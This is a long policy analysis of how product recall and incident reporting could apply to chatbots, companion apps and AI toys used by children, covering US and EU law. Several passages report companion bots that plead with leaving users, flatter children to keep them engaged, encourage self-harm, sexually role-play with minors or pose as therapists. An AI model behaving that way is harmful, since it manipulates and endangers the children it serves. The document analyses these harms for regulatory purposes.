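# Incident reporting and recall for AI products used by children

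## The recall system and the AI products children use

A product recall is a formal measure in which a company withdraws, repairs, replaces or refunds a hazardous product and tells the people who own it. Recalls depend on incident reporting, in which companies, hospitals and families tell a regulator when a product harmed someone or plausibly could have. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal agency more than fifty years old, regulates toys, cribs and most other household goods. Children now also use chatbots and talking toys. Unlike a crib, most of such a product runs on the company's computers, where the company can change it at any time, and this difference matters at every step of a recall.

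The CPSC is small for its task. In fiscal year 2020, it had 539 staff and a budget of $132.5 million for a market worth $1.6 trillion, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020). Its position has probably worsened since. Former staff quoted in Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken* (2026) fear that more than a year of cuts has left it weaker than ever. The commission regained a quorum only on September 8, 2026, when the second of two new commissioners took the oath, according to its announcement, *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026).

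### One toy recall, from complaint to refund

Boo Bunnie is a small plush animal with a removable, water-filled plastic cube inside, which parents chill to comfort a child. American shops and websites sold the toy from August 2017, for $9 and up. The cube can crack into small parts and sharp edges, and by spring 2026 the CPSC had 20 reports of this. In one case, a child swallowed sharp pieces. The agency's notice, *CBC Group Recalls Stephan Baby Boo Bunnie and Friends Children's Toys* (2026), is the public part of a five-stage process: report, assessment, corrective plan, public notice and follow-up.

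Families and hospitals can report hazards, and companies have a legal duty to report them quickly. The cube was on sale for more than eight years, but nobody outside the company and the CPSC can tell how long anyone knew about the cracking or how long the case took from the first complaint. The notice gives neither the date of that complaint nor the date CBC Group, the distributor, contacted the agency. The law generally bars the CPSC from publishing what companies report, according to the agency's guidance for businesses.

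CPSC staff normally assess a report by gathering evidence and deciding whether to make a "preliminary determination" that the product has a defect serious enough to create a substantial risk of injury to the public. Many reports go no further because staff conclude that the risk is not substantial. Staff made no preliminary determination for Boo Bunnie because CBC Group used Fast Track, a programme in which staff omit that step if the company immediately stops selling the product and offers a refund, replacement or repair. According to CPSC's *Fast Track Questions*, the programme excludes products that may violate a mandatory standard, so the agency presumably handled the cube as a suspected defect and not as a breach of the toy rules.

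A company on Fast Track must have a corrective action plan ready to carry out within 20 working days. The plan names the remedy and includes a news release issued jointly with the CPSC, a poster for shops, letters to everyone in the distribution chain, announcements on the company's home page and social media, and arrangements for handling returns. CPSC's *Recall Checklist* also has the company stop production, set aside its stock, tell shops to do the same, and redesign future units to prevent the hazard. Redesigned units get new model or serial numbers so that people can tell them from defective ones.

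The public notice came out on April 30, 2026, and covered about 227,500 toys in the United States and about 1,400 in Canada. Owners should take the cube away from the child, write "Recalled" on it in permanent marker and upload a photograph, and they then receive a prepaid return label. Those with proof of purchase get a full refund, and those without it get $10, or $20 in store credit. Even in a simple case, basic facts can be hard to establish. Health Canada's *Stephan Baby Boo Bunnie and Friends Children's Toys recalled* (2026), the Canadian half of the same joint recall, lists 220,702 American units rather than about 227,500, and gives May 2025 as the end of sales, while the CPSC gives January 2026.

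Follow-up then runs for months. The company regularly files a form, described in CPSC's *Monthly Progress Report System*, with the number of units corrected so far and any new incidents. Agency staff read these forms and contact shops and consumers. The count of corrected units is imperfect because, as GAO pointed out, owners of cheap products may throw them away, which isn't recorded as a refund.

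### Why the checks come mostly after sale

The CPSC did not have to approve Boo Bunnie before it went on sale. American law treats consumer goods differently from drugs, whose makers must first prove them safe. Industry largely drafts the standards for most household products. These standards are voluntary, and the CPSC must usually defer to them (Congressional Research Service, 2018). It may write a mandatory rule only where a voluntary standard would not reduce the risk enough, or where companies are unlikely to follow it. To order a recall against a company's will, the CPSC generally has to hold an administrative hearing, and the company can then go to court. The agency therefore negotiates with companies, and in fiscal year 2019 it coordinated 259 voluntary recalls covering roughly 20 million units.

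Children's products face more checks before sale than most products. An independent laboratory accepted by the CPSC must test nearly all of them against the safety rules for that type of product. The maker or importer then issues a Children's Product Certificate based on the results. CPSC's *Third Party Testing Guidance* also requires periodic tests while production continues, and new tests and a new certificate after any "material change" to the product that affects compliance.

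These tests catch hazards covered by an existing rule, such as lead in a toy. Other hazards show up only when thousands of children use a product, and the country relies on reports and recalls to deal with those. This approach is reasonable for plastic and fabric, whose dangers are fairly well known, but riskier for a new kind of product, which has few rules to test against and so depends almost entirely on reports.

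### Three kinds of AI product

General assistants such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini answer questions on almost any subject. They weren't designed mainly for children, but teenagers use them heavily. In autumn 2025 the polling organisation Pew found that 59% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used ChatGPT, 23% Gemini and 20% Meta AI (Engadget, *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*). Most of this use is ordinary. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 57% of teens had used chatbots to look for information, 54% for schoolwork and 47% for fun.

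Younger children use them as well, although the popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports that 67% of them had ever used a chatbot, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12. In a separate survey by the same organisation, published in October in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), the figure for the 9-to-12 group was just under half. It was 36% for nine-year-olds and 73% for thirteen-year-olds. The JED Foundation, a mental health charity, found that 90% of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 had used one, according to NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026). Some variation is expected because the samples and questions differ,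 but two-thirds is a fair working figure for American children who have ever tried a chatbot. Fewer use AI regularly. In the October survey, 47% of teenagers and 26% of the younger group used it at least weekly.

Companion apps, such as Character.AI and Replika, offer a relationship with a character. The user talks to the character over weeks or months, and the app keeps track of their past conversations. In *From Bans to Recalls*, a Brookings Institution policy brief, Bernstein (2026) describes bots that speak in a human voice, have invented life stories and express needs of their own, sometimes pleading with a user who tries to leave.

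The number of children who use such apps is easy to overstate. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* gives the widely quoted figure that 72% of American teenagers had used AI companions by 2025. But the questionnaire, reproduced in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), also counted teenagers who used ChatGPT or Claude as a companion. Pew's figure for Character.AI alone was 9%, which is probably closer to the true figure for dedicated apps, although it leaves out Replika and other such apps.

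The low figure is not very reassuring, because children have the same kind of conversation with general assistants. Of the children in the March 2026 survey who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. In the JED survey, nearly two-thirds of students used chatbots both for schoolwork and for company or when in distress. Bernstein notes that ChatGPT, Meta AI and Snapchat now have companion features. A regulator that looked only at apps sold as companions would miss much of this use.

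Children too young to type can use AI through toys. An AI toy is usually a microphone and a speaker inside a plush or plastic body. It sends the child's speech over the internet to a server, where software transcribes it, a language model writes a reply, and more software converts the reply to speech for the toy to play. Products on the market include Bondu, Miko 3 and toys made by Curio. In January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) advised parents not to give AI toys to children aged five or under, and to be extremely cautious about them for children up to the age of 12.

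Figures for AI toys are weaker than those for chatbots. Education Week's *'Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies'* (2026) reported a December 2025 poll of 1,004 parents of children up to age eight, in which 49% had bought an AI toy or were considering one. Because that figure combines the two groups, it doesn't show how many had bought one. The Independent's *Half of UK children own AI toys despite parental safety fears* (2026) reported a British poll which found that half of children owned an "AI-enabled toy or device", a category that could include much more than talking toys.

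### What determines a chatbot's behaviour

When a plastic cube cracks, the cause is somewhere in the cube, but a chatbot's reply comes from several layers of software that more than one company may control. If a fourteen-year-old tells a companion app that nobody at school likes her, each of those layers may affect the reply she gets.

Before her message reaches the model, the app puts other text in front of it. This text includes hidden instructions, called the system prompt, that set the character's name and manner and list subjects to avoid. The operator (the company that makes the chatbot available to users, whether or not it built the underlying model) writes these in ordinary language. On some companion apps, users who create characters also write some of the instructions. The app may also add notes from earlier sessions, called memory. These might record that her parents are separating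 or that she likes the character to call her by a nickname. The operator's software selects what to save and when to bring it back, though many apps let users delete entries.

All of this goes to the trained model, a very large set of numbers called parameters. A developer has adjusted them using huge amounts of text and then many judgements of good and bad replies. The parameters account for the model's general tendencies, such as how readily it flatters and how it responds to talk of self-harm. The software usually picks each word partly at random from the likely ones, so the same message can get a different answer a minute later.

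Who controls the model depends on how the operator obtained it. Many operators rent a model from a developer over the internet. The developer keeps the parameters but may let customers train an adjusted version. Other operators use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. They can retrain their copies as they like, and the developer cannot change or recall those copies.

Filters are separate programs that check the girl's message and the reply. They can block a reply or replace it with a helpline number. The developer, the operator or both may run them. Age settings affect which instructions and filters apply to her. The operator may rely on the birth date she typed, on parental controls, or on an estimate of her age based on how she writes. Common Sense Media observes that ChatGPT works without signing up, so the operator has even less information about some children.

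Any of these layers can change while the app looks the same. An operator can rewrite the hidden instructions in an afternoon. A developer can put a new model behind an old product name, and the operator that rents it may not know everything that has changed. Memory changes with every conversation, so two children using the same app on the same day are in effect using slightly different products. A talking plush animal may behave differently in March than it did at Christmas, even though its certificate is the same. If the maker switched to a different plastic, the rules on material change could require new laboratory tests, but those rules deal with parts and materials, and an edit to the hidden instructions changes neither.

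Bernstein argues that recall is nonetheless the most urgent tool for companion bots, since so many are already on the market. She points out that most recalls in other industries are voluntary, and that the power to order one works mainly by giving every company a reason to test carefully, even when the power is unused. That includes companies that now fear losing users to less careful rivals. This is a good argument for having the power, but it leaves open how anyone would use it on a product made of layers.

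Some stages of the Boo Bunnie case would be harder to carry out for a chatbot. A parent can see that a cube has cracked but may not see a bad conversation on a child's phone. In the March 2026 survey, 17% of young chatbot users said a chatbot had shown or told them something that was not OK or not meant for their age, and only a third of those had told a trusted adult. An engineer can break a second cube to see how it fails, but the version of a chatbot that produced a harmful reply may no longer be running when an investigator asks for it. The remedy, however, could be far quicker than posting cubes back to Arizona, because one change on a server reaches every user of a hosted service at once. This leaves the question of which of the five stages can carry over to such a product largely unchanged and which ones regulators and companies must rebuild.

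## Deciding which products are covered and which authority is in charge

None of the five stages can begin until some authority has power over the product. The CPSC clearly has power over a plush toy, but whether it has any over a chatbot depends on a definition that Congress wrote in 1972. Bernstein concludes that no American agency can currently order a companion chatbot off the market.

### Is a chatbot a consumer product?

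Under the Consumer Product Safety Act, a consumer product is any "article, or component part thereof" that a company makes or distributes for consumers to buy or use at home, at school, in recreation or elsewhere. The act lists exceptions, mostly goods that have their own regulator, such as cars, food, drugs and medical devices. The exceptions don't include software or free products, so an operator couldn't avoid the act by charging nothing.

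The difficulty is the word "article", which normally means a physical object. An operator resisting a recall would argue that it provides a service, since a child who opens the app receives only replies from a distant computer. The CPSC could answer that a company distributes the app and the child uses it at home, which satisfies the rest of the definition. The operator probably has the better argument. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so the CPSC would need a judge willing to read a word in a 1972 law broadly enough to cover ChatGPT.

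Coverage also depends on the kind of harm, because the act deals with risks of death, personal injury, and serious or frequent illness. Suicide and self-harm fit that description, but a sexual conversation with a twelve-year-old or a child's growing dependence on an AI companion fits less clearly. A court might accept diagnosed depression as an illness.

A talking toy is an easier case. The toy is an article, and its microphone, speaker and stored software are parts of it. If it is mainly for children aged 12 or under, it is also a children's product and needs the laboratory tests and the certificate. The CPSC has dealt with faulty software in a household device before. In 2014 it announced a recall of about 440,000 Nest smoke alarms because owners could accidentally silence an alarm by waving at it. The remedy was an internet update that switched the feature off.

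It is less clear whether the act covers the language model behind a toy, since the model usually runs on another company's server. Suppose a plush bear explains to a four-year-old how to strike a match. The bear can't talk without the model, so it makes sense to treat the model as a component. But the act places duties on the makers, importers, distributors and sellers of consumer products, and a developer that rents out a general-purpose model may be none of these. In practice, the toy company would have to answer to the CPSC and then press its supplier for a fix.

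A legislature could end most of this argument with one sentence stating that chatbots are products. Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model law supported by more than 70 organisations, starts from that premise and compares chatbots to a charger that starts a fire. Lawmakers would still have to decide which harms count.

### What *Garcia v. Character Technologies* decided

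The best-known American ruling on the question came from a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a fourteen-year-old in Florida who had spent months talking to a character on Character.AI before he died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's operator, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. Character Technologies argued that its app was a service and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the words the app produced.

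On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. On free speech, she wrote that she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech. She also let Garcia pursue claims against Google, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component.

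The ruling is narrower than many summaries suggest. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's account is true, so Conway did not find that the app was defective or that it caused the death. She applied Florida's law on compensation, not the federal act, and the act's word "article" did not come up. Other courts do not have to follow her. No higher court will review the ruling, because Google and Character.AI settled in January 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reported. They disclosed no terms and admitted no liability, according to the blog post *98 Bills. 34 States. The AI Chatbot Crackdown Is Here* (2026).

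Conway's line between design and expression is attractive but hard to apply to a product that generates its own words. In the earlier example, a fourteen-year-old tells a companion app that nobody at school likes her. The memory feature that stores this is design. If the character then says it is her only real friend, that sentence looks like expression, but the developer trained the model in a way that made such sentences likely, and training is also design. A regulator would do better to look at what the product does across thousands of conversations, where a pattern is easier to trace to a decision by the company.

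### How European law handles the same products

European Union law depends less on whether a product is a physical object. The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, covers any "item" that a company supplies to consumers, paid or free, including as part of a service. It also covers items that consumers are likely to use even if the maker intended them for someone else. Anyone assessing safety must consider vulnerable users, such as children, and functions that learn or change over time. The regulation doesn't expressly mention software supplied without a device, so there is some doubt about whether it covers an app on its own.

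The EU has adopted a new Toy Safety Regulation, which covers products for play by children under 14. It will apply from August 2030, and a 2009 directive governs toys until then. Under the new regulation, makers of digitally connected toys will have to consider risks to children's mental health as well as sharp edges and chemicals. American toy law does not explicitly require makers to consider mental health.

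The revised Product Liability Directive goes furthest on definitions. It lists software as a product and counts medically recognised damage to psychological health as harm. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Its preamble excludes information as such, including the content of digital files, so European courts may face the same problem with design and expression that Judge Conway faced. The directive only helps people claim compensation, and regulators can't use it to withdraw a product.

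The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by use. Its list of high-risk uses includes education and employment but not companion chatbots. AI in a toy can be high-risk if it serves a safety function and the toy needs an outside assessment. The duties for high-risk systems have been postponed. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 and, for AI built into regulated products, August 2, 2028. Europe has the better definitions, but because of the delay, a European child who gets a talking toy this Christmas has to rely mostly on the general regulation and the 2009 directive.

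### Defining the product by purpose, capability or effect

American legislators have been quickly writing their own definitions. In early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. By June, 11 states had passed chatbot laws, according to *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026).

One approach, preferred by the Washington think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), is to cover only products that companies build as companions. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) objects that the first version of the CHAT Act, a Senate bill, was presented as a bill about companions, yet would have covered ChatGPT, Gemini and even Apple's Siri. A definition based on purpose would exclude a chatbot that helps customers return shoes. Its weakness is that the company chooses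 the purpose, and children also confide in general assistants.

California's SB 243, the companion chatbot law that took effect in January 2026, defines the products it covers by what they can do. It applies to AI systems that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many interactions. It exempts customer service bots, game characters whose replies are limited to the game, and simple voice-controlled speakers. Critics say such definitions cover nearly everything. Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* quotes Adam Kovacevich, head of an industry group with funding from Google, Apple and Amazon, on a stricter bill, AB 1064. He wrote that it would be hard to find an AI tool outside the bill's definition, and he worried about its effect on educational tools. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in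 October 2025, partly because he thought it could end up barring minors altogether from the tools it covered.

Kovacevich has a point that the definition is broad, since almost any good chatbot with a memory can keep up a relationship. Whether that is a problem depends on which rules apply to the products it covers. A duty to report serious harm would put little burden on a homework app that never causes any, but a ban would take away all its young users.

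Bernstein would decide coverage by a product's effects. American regulators treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends a medical use. She wants health regulation to cover any product that affects health in practice, whatever its maker intended, so a company could not escape it just by avoiding the word "companion". But this approach is somewhat circular, because nobody knows a new product's effects until someone has collected evidence about them, and one purpose of coverage is to collect that evidence.

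The definitions are easier to reconcile if they apply to different duties. A law could decide who must report based on what a product can do, and whose product must change based on the effects it has. The reporting duty would then cover general assistants early and with little burden. The revised CHAT Act, introduced in July 2026, sorts chatbots into tiers, which ITIF supports even though it disliked the original bill.

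### Thresholds and exemptions

Coverage can also depend on how large a company or its user base is. The EU's Digital Services Act reserves its heaviest duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A high threshold makes less sense for children's products, because a companion app with a few thousand users can do serious harm to each of them. The CPSC's treatment of small toymakers is a better model. A maker with annual revenue of roughly a million dollars or less can skip some laboratory tests on a product if it makes no more than 7,500 units, but must still meet the safety rules and report hazards.

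Exemptions can leave major products outside a law that defines its coverage broadly. In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho that closely resembled a new Oregon law. Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could exclude companies such as Meta and Google. The bills also restricted lawsuits by victims, and the strictest versions allowed only the state's attorney general to enforce the law. Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative proposed changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Advocates suspect that Google supplied the wording, but its lobbying does not prove that it did. A vice president of the industry group Chamber of Progress said he had seen no model bill, and Google did not answer questions about its role.

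By June, Colorado, Georgia, Idaho and Nebraska were among the states with chatbot laws, though legislators may have changed the exemptions before the final votes. The exemption for built-in chatbots is hard to defend on safety grounds, because a child using a messaging app can come across a chatbot there without looking for one. An exemption for shopping assistants, like the one in the federal SAFE BOTS Act, is much more reasonable, because few children get attached to them.

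The bills also differ on what an operator must know about a user's age. Hawaii's applied its extra rules only where the company had actual knowledge or reasonable certainty that the user was a minor, and Arizona's only to account holders who were minors. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, called such wording a loophole, since many people use free chatbots without an account. Chamber of Progress, by contrast, objected that Hawaii's wording could push companies into intrusive age checks. Both worries are fair where a law restricts what children may see. Reporting is different because an operator could report every serious injury it learns of and include the person's age if known.

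### Whether app stores should answer for the apps they carry

Many companion apps come from small companies, some abroad, a problem the CPSC has also faced with physical goods. In July 2024 its commissioners decided unanimously that Amazon was legally a distributor of more than 400,000 items that outside merchants had sold through its warehouses. The items included carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound and children's sleepwear that broke flammability rules. Amazon said it was only a logistics provider, a category the act exempts, but the exemption covers companies that solely receive, hold or transport goods, and the commissioners found that Amazon did much more. In January 2025 they ordered it to notify buyers and offer refunds, and two months later Amazon sued to overturn the order.

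Apple and Google review apps, deliver them to phones, handle many of the payments and can remove an app from sale. Bernstein wants the law to require them to remove non-compliant companion apps from their American stores. She also suggests putting pressure on payment processors, as the United States has done with online gambling. This would probably work well against a small foreign operator with no office to sue. App stores also have records of which accounts downloaded an app, whereas toy shops rarely know who bought a toy.

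It would work less well against the largest services, which children can open in a web browser. Removing an app from a store doesn't normally delete it from phones that already have it. A store also can't see the conversations, so it can't judge whether an app is safe. A reasonable rule would make stores act on a regulator's notice and pass warnings to users, while the operator would keep the duty to investigate and fix the product. The Amazon decision is only a rough precedent for such a rule because it concerned physical goods in a warehouse. Congress or a state would need to write the stores' duties into law.

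### Are bans on companion chatbots really recalls?

Bernstein proposes more broadly that companion chatbots be treated as a public health problem. She describes three layers of harm. Some bots lack guardrails and have encouraged self-harm or engaged minors in sexual role play. Many use flattery and a human manner to keep people talking. The third harm is slower: children spend time with a bot instead of in the awkward friendships through which they learn to get along with others. She would require new products to be approved before launch, as drugs are, and would rely on recall for those already on the market.

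She then argues that bills people call bans already contain an early form of this recall power. Her main example is the GUARD Act, a Senate bill from October 2025 that would keep minors off AI companions entirely. She considers such a bill a recall because it takes a type of product away from children until companies redesign it, and leaves other chatbots alone. She thinks the name matters because people hear "ban" as permanent and paternalistic, but accept that a recalled product can come back. She doesn't count as recalls bills that let parents consent, since some children would keep access, or bills like Virginia's SB 796, which would impose a duty of loyalty to users.

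The comparison holds for the effect on companies, which would have to change the product or lose the market, but it is otherwise strained because American product law has separate powers for bans and recalls. A recall follows evidence about a particular product, as with Boo Bunnie, and gives its owners a remedy, while a ban covers a whole category, including products that have harmed nobody. In 2019 Fisher-Price recalled its Rock 'n Play, an inclined sleeper that the company and the CPSC had linked to infant deaths. Three years later Congress banned inclined sleepers as a class. The ban gave no refund to parents who already owned a sleeper from another brand.

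The route back to the market is also less clear than Bernstein suggests. Boo Bunnie's distributor could in principle return with a cube that doesn't crack, which an engineer could check. Bernstein would have companies show that a companion doesn't disrupt children's social development. That could take years of study, and the present evidence is mixed. She cites research that associated heavy, long-term use with more loneliness but also found some advantages in moderate use. In another study in her notes, 3% of participants said that the companion app Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. If no company could show that it had met the standard, the recall would be permanent in practice.

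None of this refutes the case for restricting companions for young children. Bernstein is right that delay makes later changes harder on children, because they form attachments. But such a restriction needs its own evidence, and it can't replace a recall system, which has to find out which product went wrong and for whom.

### The case for parental controls

ITIF opposes both banning chatbots for minors and requiring age checks for everyone. It wants parents to have simple tools to set time limits, filter content and switch off rewards. It also proposes a "child flag" that a parent would turn on once when setting up a phone or computer. The device would then signal to apps and websites that the user is a child, without anyone handing over an identity document. ITIF supports some narrow duties on companies, including protocols for conversations about suicide. It argues that a broad duty to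 prevent "harm" would lead nervous companies to block useful conversations about mental health or sexuality.

A fifteen-year-old with nobody to talk to may be worse off if a chatbot refuses to discuss what is wrong. ITIF cites a study in which one in eight adolescents used chatbots for mental health advice, and shortages of mental health professionals affect more than 122 million Americans. The child flag is also a good idea, particularly for services that work without an account, though it fails when a child borrows a parent's laptop.

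Parental controls work only if a parent sets them up and the child doesn't bypass them, and Bernstein says children routinely bypass them. They also depend on parents knowing that something is wrong, which children often don't tell them. More basically, one family's settings protect only that family. If an update makes a chatbot worse at handling talk of self-harm, parents who notice can protect their own child, but they have no way to warn anyone else or get the update reversed.

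A legislator could therefore adopt ITIF's proposals alongside reporting and recall. The think tank also recommends voluntary safety standards like those for other consumer products. The CPSC can act when standards for those products fail, but chatbot standards would have no comparable agency to back them up.

### The free-speech objection

Opponents can also argue that a chatbot's replies are speech, and that the government may not withdraw speech because it disapproves of the content. Bernstein answers that courts have so far declined to treat companion chatbots' output as protected. She relies on *Garcia*, but the judge there only postponed the question and also allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive speech. Her other case is stronger on the facts. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addicting and harming a young user, and she points out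 that the case depended on the products' design. But a jury verdict sets no precedent, and a social media feed mostly arranges posts that other people wrote, whereas a chatbot's fault is often in the words it produces.

The Supreme Court has ruled both ways on laws restricting what minors can access. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), it struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and rejected the argument that interactive media deserve less protection. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on websites with sexual material harmful to minors. A rule against sexual role play with children therefore has a good chance of surviving. A rule against bots that express affection is much more likely to be struck down, because an official would have to read the bot's words to know whether it had broken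 the rule. Bernstein calls such features functional, but that description is more convincing for reminders, rewards and memory than for flattery.

Reporting duties are probably the safest legally, provided they require only facts. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech, because this forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. A company can report that a child was hurt, with the date and the version of the model, without giving an opinion.

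### Which authority could do the job

Bernstein leaves open whether recall power should sit with a health agency (she has the Food and Drug Administration in mind), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or a new body. The FTC is the federal consumer protection agency, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) and state attorneys general are also candidates.

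| Authority | What it can already do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| CPSC | Negotiate or order recalls of AI toys; collect injury reports | Clear power over software without a device; experience with psychological harm |
| FTC | Demand company records; sue over unfair or deceptive conduct; enforce children's privacy rules | An injury database; a recall procedure |
| State attorneys general | Sue under consumer law and the new chatbot laws | Reach beyond their own state; in many cases, technical staff |
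| FDA | Review and recall software that its maker intends for medical use | Power over products without a medical purpose |

The FDA knows the most about weighing health benefits against harms. Bernstein says that her approach does not require expanding the agency's authority, only changing how regulators define their scope. This seems too optimistic, because regulating products by their impact instead of their intended use would require a new law. The focus on intended use is in the statute itself, and in 2016 Congress expressly excluded general wellness software from the definition of a medical device.

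The FTC has the most relevant experience with hosted software. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots and limit harm to children. In 2022 it settled a case against the former Weight Watchers over Kurbo, a diet app for children. The settlement required the company to delete algorithms it had built with data collected from children without their parents' consent. That comes fairly close to withdrawing a model, but it depended on a privacy violation. The agency has no routine for receiving a report that a child was hurt and acting on it within days.

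State attorneys general have moved faster. Kentucky's attorney general was the first to sue Character.AI on behalf of a state, according to Bloomberg Government, and Pennsylvania announced a suit in May 2026 alleging that one of the company's chatbots posed as a licensed mental health professional. Lawsuits like these can force a company to change, but they are slow and each covers the residents of only one state. Jaisimha warned that some offices lack the staff to enforce chatbot laws and must ask legislators for money.

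The CPSC has systems for handling incident reports and recalls, but it has had a difficult two years. In May 2025, its three Democratic commissioners voted to keep the Department of Government Efficiency, President Trump's cost-cutting team, from entering the headquarters to fire staff. Trump dismissed all three that month. A district judge reinstated them, but an appeals court reversed his ruling in September 2026. The judge closed the case on November 30, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026). After another commissioner left in August 2025, Acting Chairman Peter Feldman ran the agency alone for about a year. The administration also proposed moving the CPSC's work into the health department, which would have ended its independence.

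Accounts of the CPSC's current state conflict. Feldman cites record enforcement, and in October 2026 the CPSC announced that its inspector general had credited the leadership with fixing old management failures. The former staff quoted by Consumer Reports are much more pessimistic. Both could be partly right, since the agency could be better managed and still have fewer people to investigate injuries. Either way, an agency this small is not ready to take on chatbots without new money and specialists in software and child psychology.

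Splitting the work seems more practical than giving all of it to one body. The CPSC could keep AI toys, while the FTC could take on chatbots and apps and gain a new power to order corrections. Both could read the same incident reports, which would help them recognize when the same faulty model is in a toy and an app. Neither agency is well protected from political pressure. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president may fire FTC commissioners at will, and the appeals court has applied the same principle to the CPSC. A president who wanted to protect a particular AI company could replace the officials investigating it, which is a strong reason to let states keep their own powers.

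### Whether Washington will override the states

Congress can pre-empt state laws, meaning that a federal law displaces them. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. The order gave children's safety special treatment, though sources differ on how much. Baker Botts' *AI chatbot regulation* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes an exemption that probably shields the core of most chatbot bills. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) describes only a request that Congress leave state child-safety laws alone. A request to Congress doesn't stop the administration from challenging a state law in court or pressuring its sponsors. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that White House officials were pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee over AI bills, but Nebraska had a chatbot law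 by June.

Several proposals in Congress would go further. In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A law about how a companion app treats a child arguably concerns the use of AI rather than its development, but an operator would probably contest that. Days later, the White House proposed that Congress block state AI laws and, in exchange, pass federal online safety measures, including the Kids Online Safety Act and age verification (Stan, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, 2026). Free-speech groups objected.

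That same month, the House passed the KIDS Act, a package that includes the Kids Online Safety Act and the SAFE BOTS Act and requires crisis referrals when a user shows signs of suicidal thinking. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The power to block a model is the closest of these measures to a recall. It might suit a model that is dangerous to everyone, but it would be a clumsy way to deal with one companion app whose hidden instructions are bad for twelve-year-olds.

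A single national system would have advantages, since a faulty chatbot reaches every state on the same day and 50 separate reporting forms would scatter the evidence. But states have begun to require operators to report conversations that go wrong. A federal law that pre-empted those rules without replacing them would be worse than the current patchwork, because regulators would have to depend on news stories and lawsuits.

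## Deciding what must be reported, by whom and how fast

A reporting law has to specify which events must be reported, which companies must report them and how soon. For household products in the United States, the main rule is section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act. Legislators writing reporting rules for AI have mostly started afresh, and their rules leave out some events that section 15(b) would cover.

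### How section 15(b) works

The duty falls on every maker, importer, distributor and retailer of a consumer product. Under the text in the U.S. Code, a company must report once it has information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that any one of the following is true:

1. The product breaks a CPSC safety rule, or a voluntary standard that the agency has formally relied on instead of writing a rule.
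2. The product breaks any other rule, standard or ban that the agency enforces.
3. The product has a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury to the public.
4. The product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.

No federal safety rule covers what a toy may say to a child, so a fault in a toy's conversation would have to qualify as a defect or an unreasonable risk to be reportable. Neither requires an injury. Under regulations the Consumer Product Safety Commission first issued in 1978, a company should study complaints, lawsuits, test results, quality-control data and relevant experience abroad, and should not wait for a serious injury before it reports. The agency presumes that an injury is serious if, for example, it involves a fracture or keeps a child out of school for more than a day. Companies should also consider long-term effects on health. The regulations'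 examples of serious injury are bodily, though a mental breakdown that keeps a teenager home from school for a week might fit the wording.

The company must report "immediately", which means within 24 hours of having reportable information. If the information is unclear, the company may investigate first, normally for no more than ten working days. After that, the agency assumes that the company knows whatever a diligent investigation would have found.

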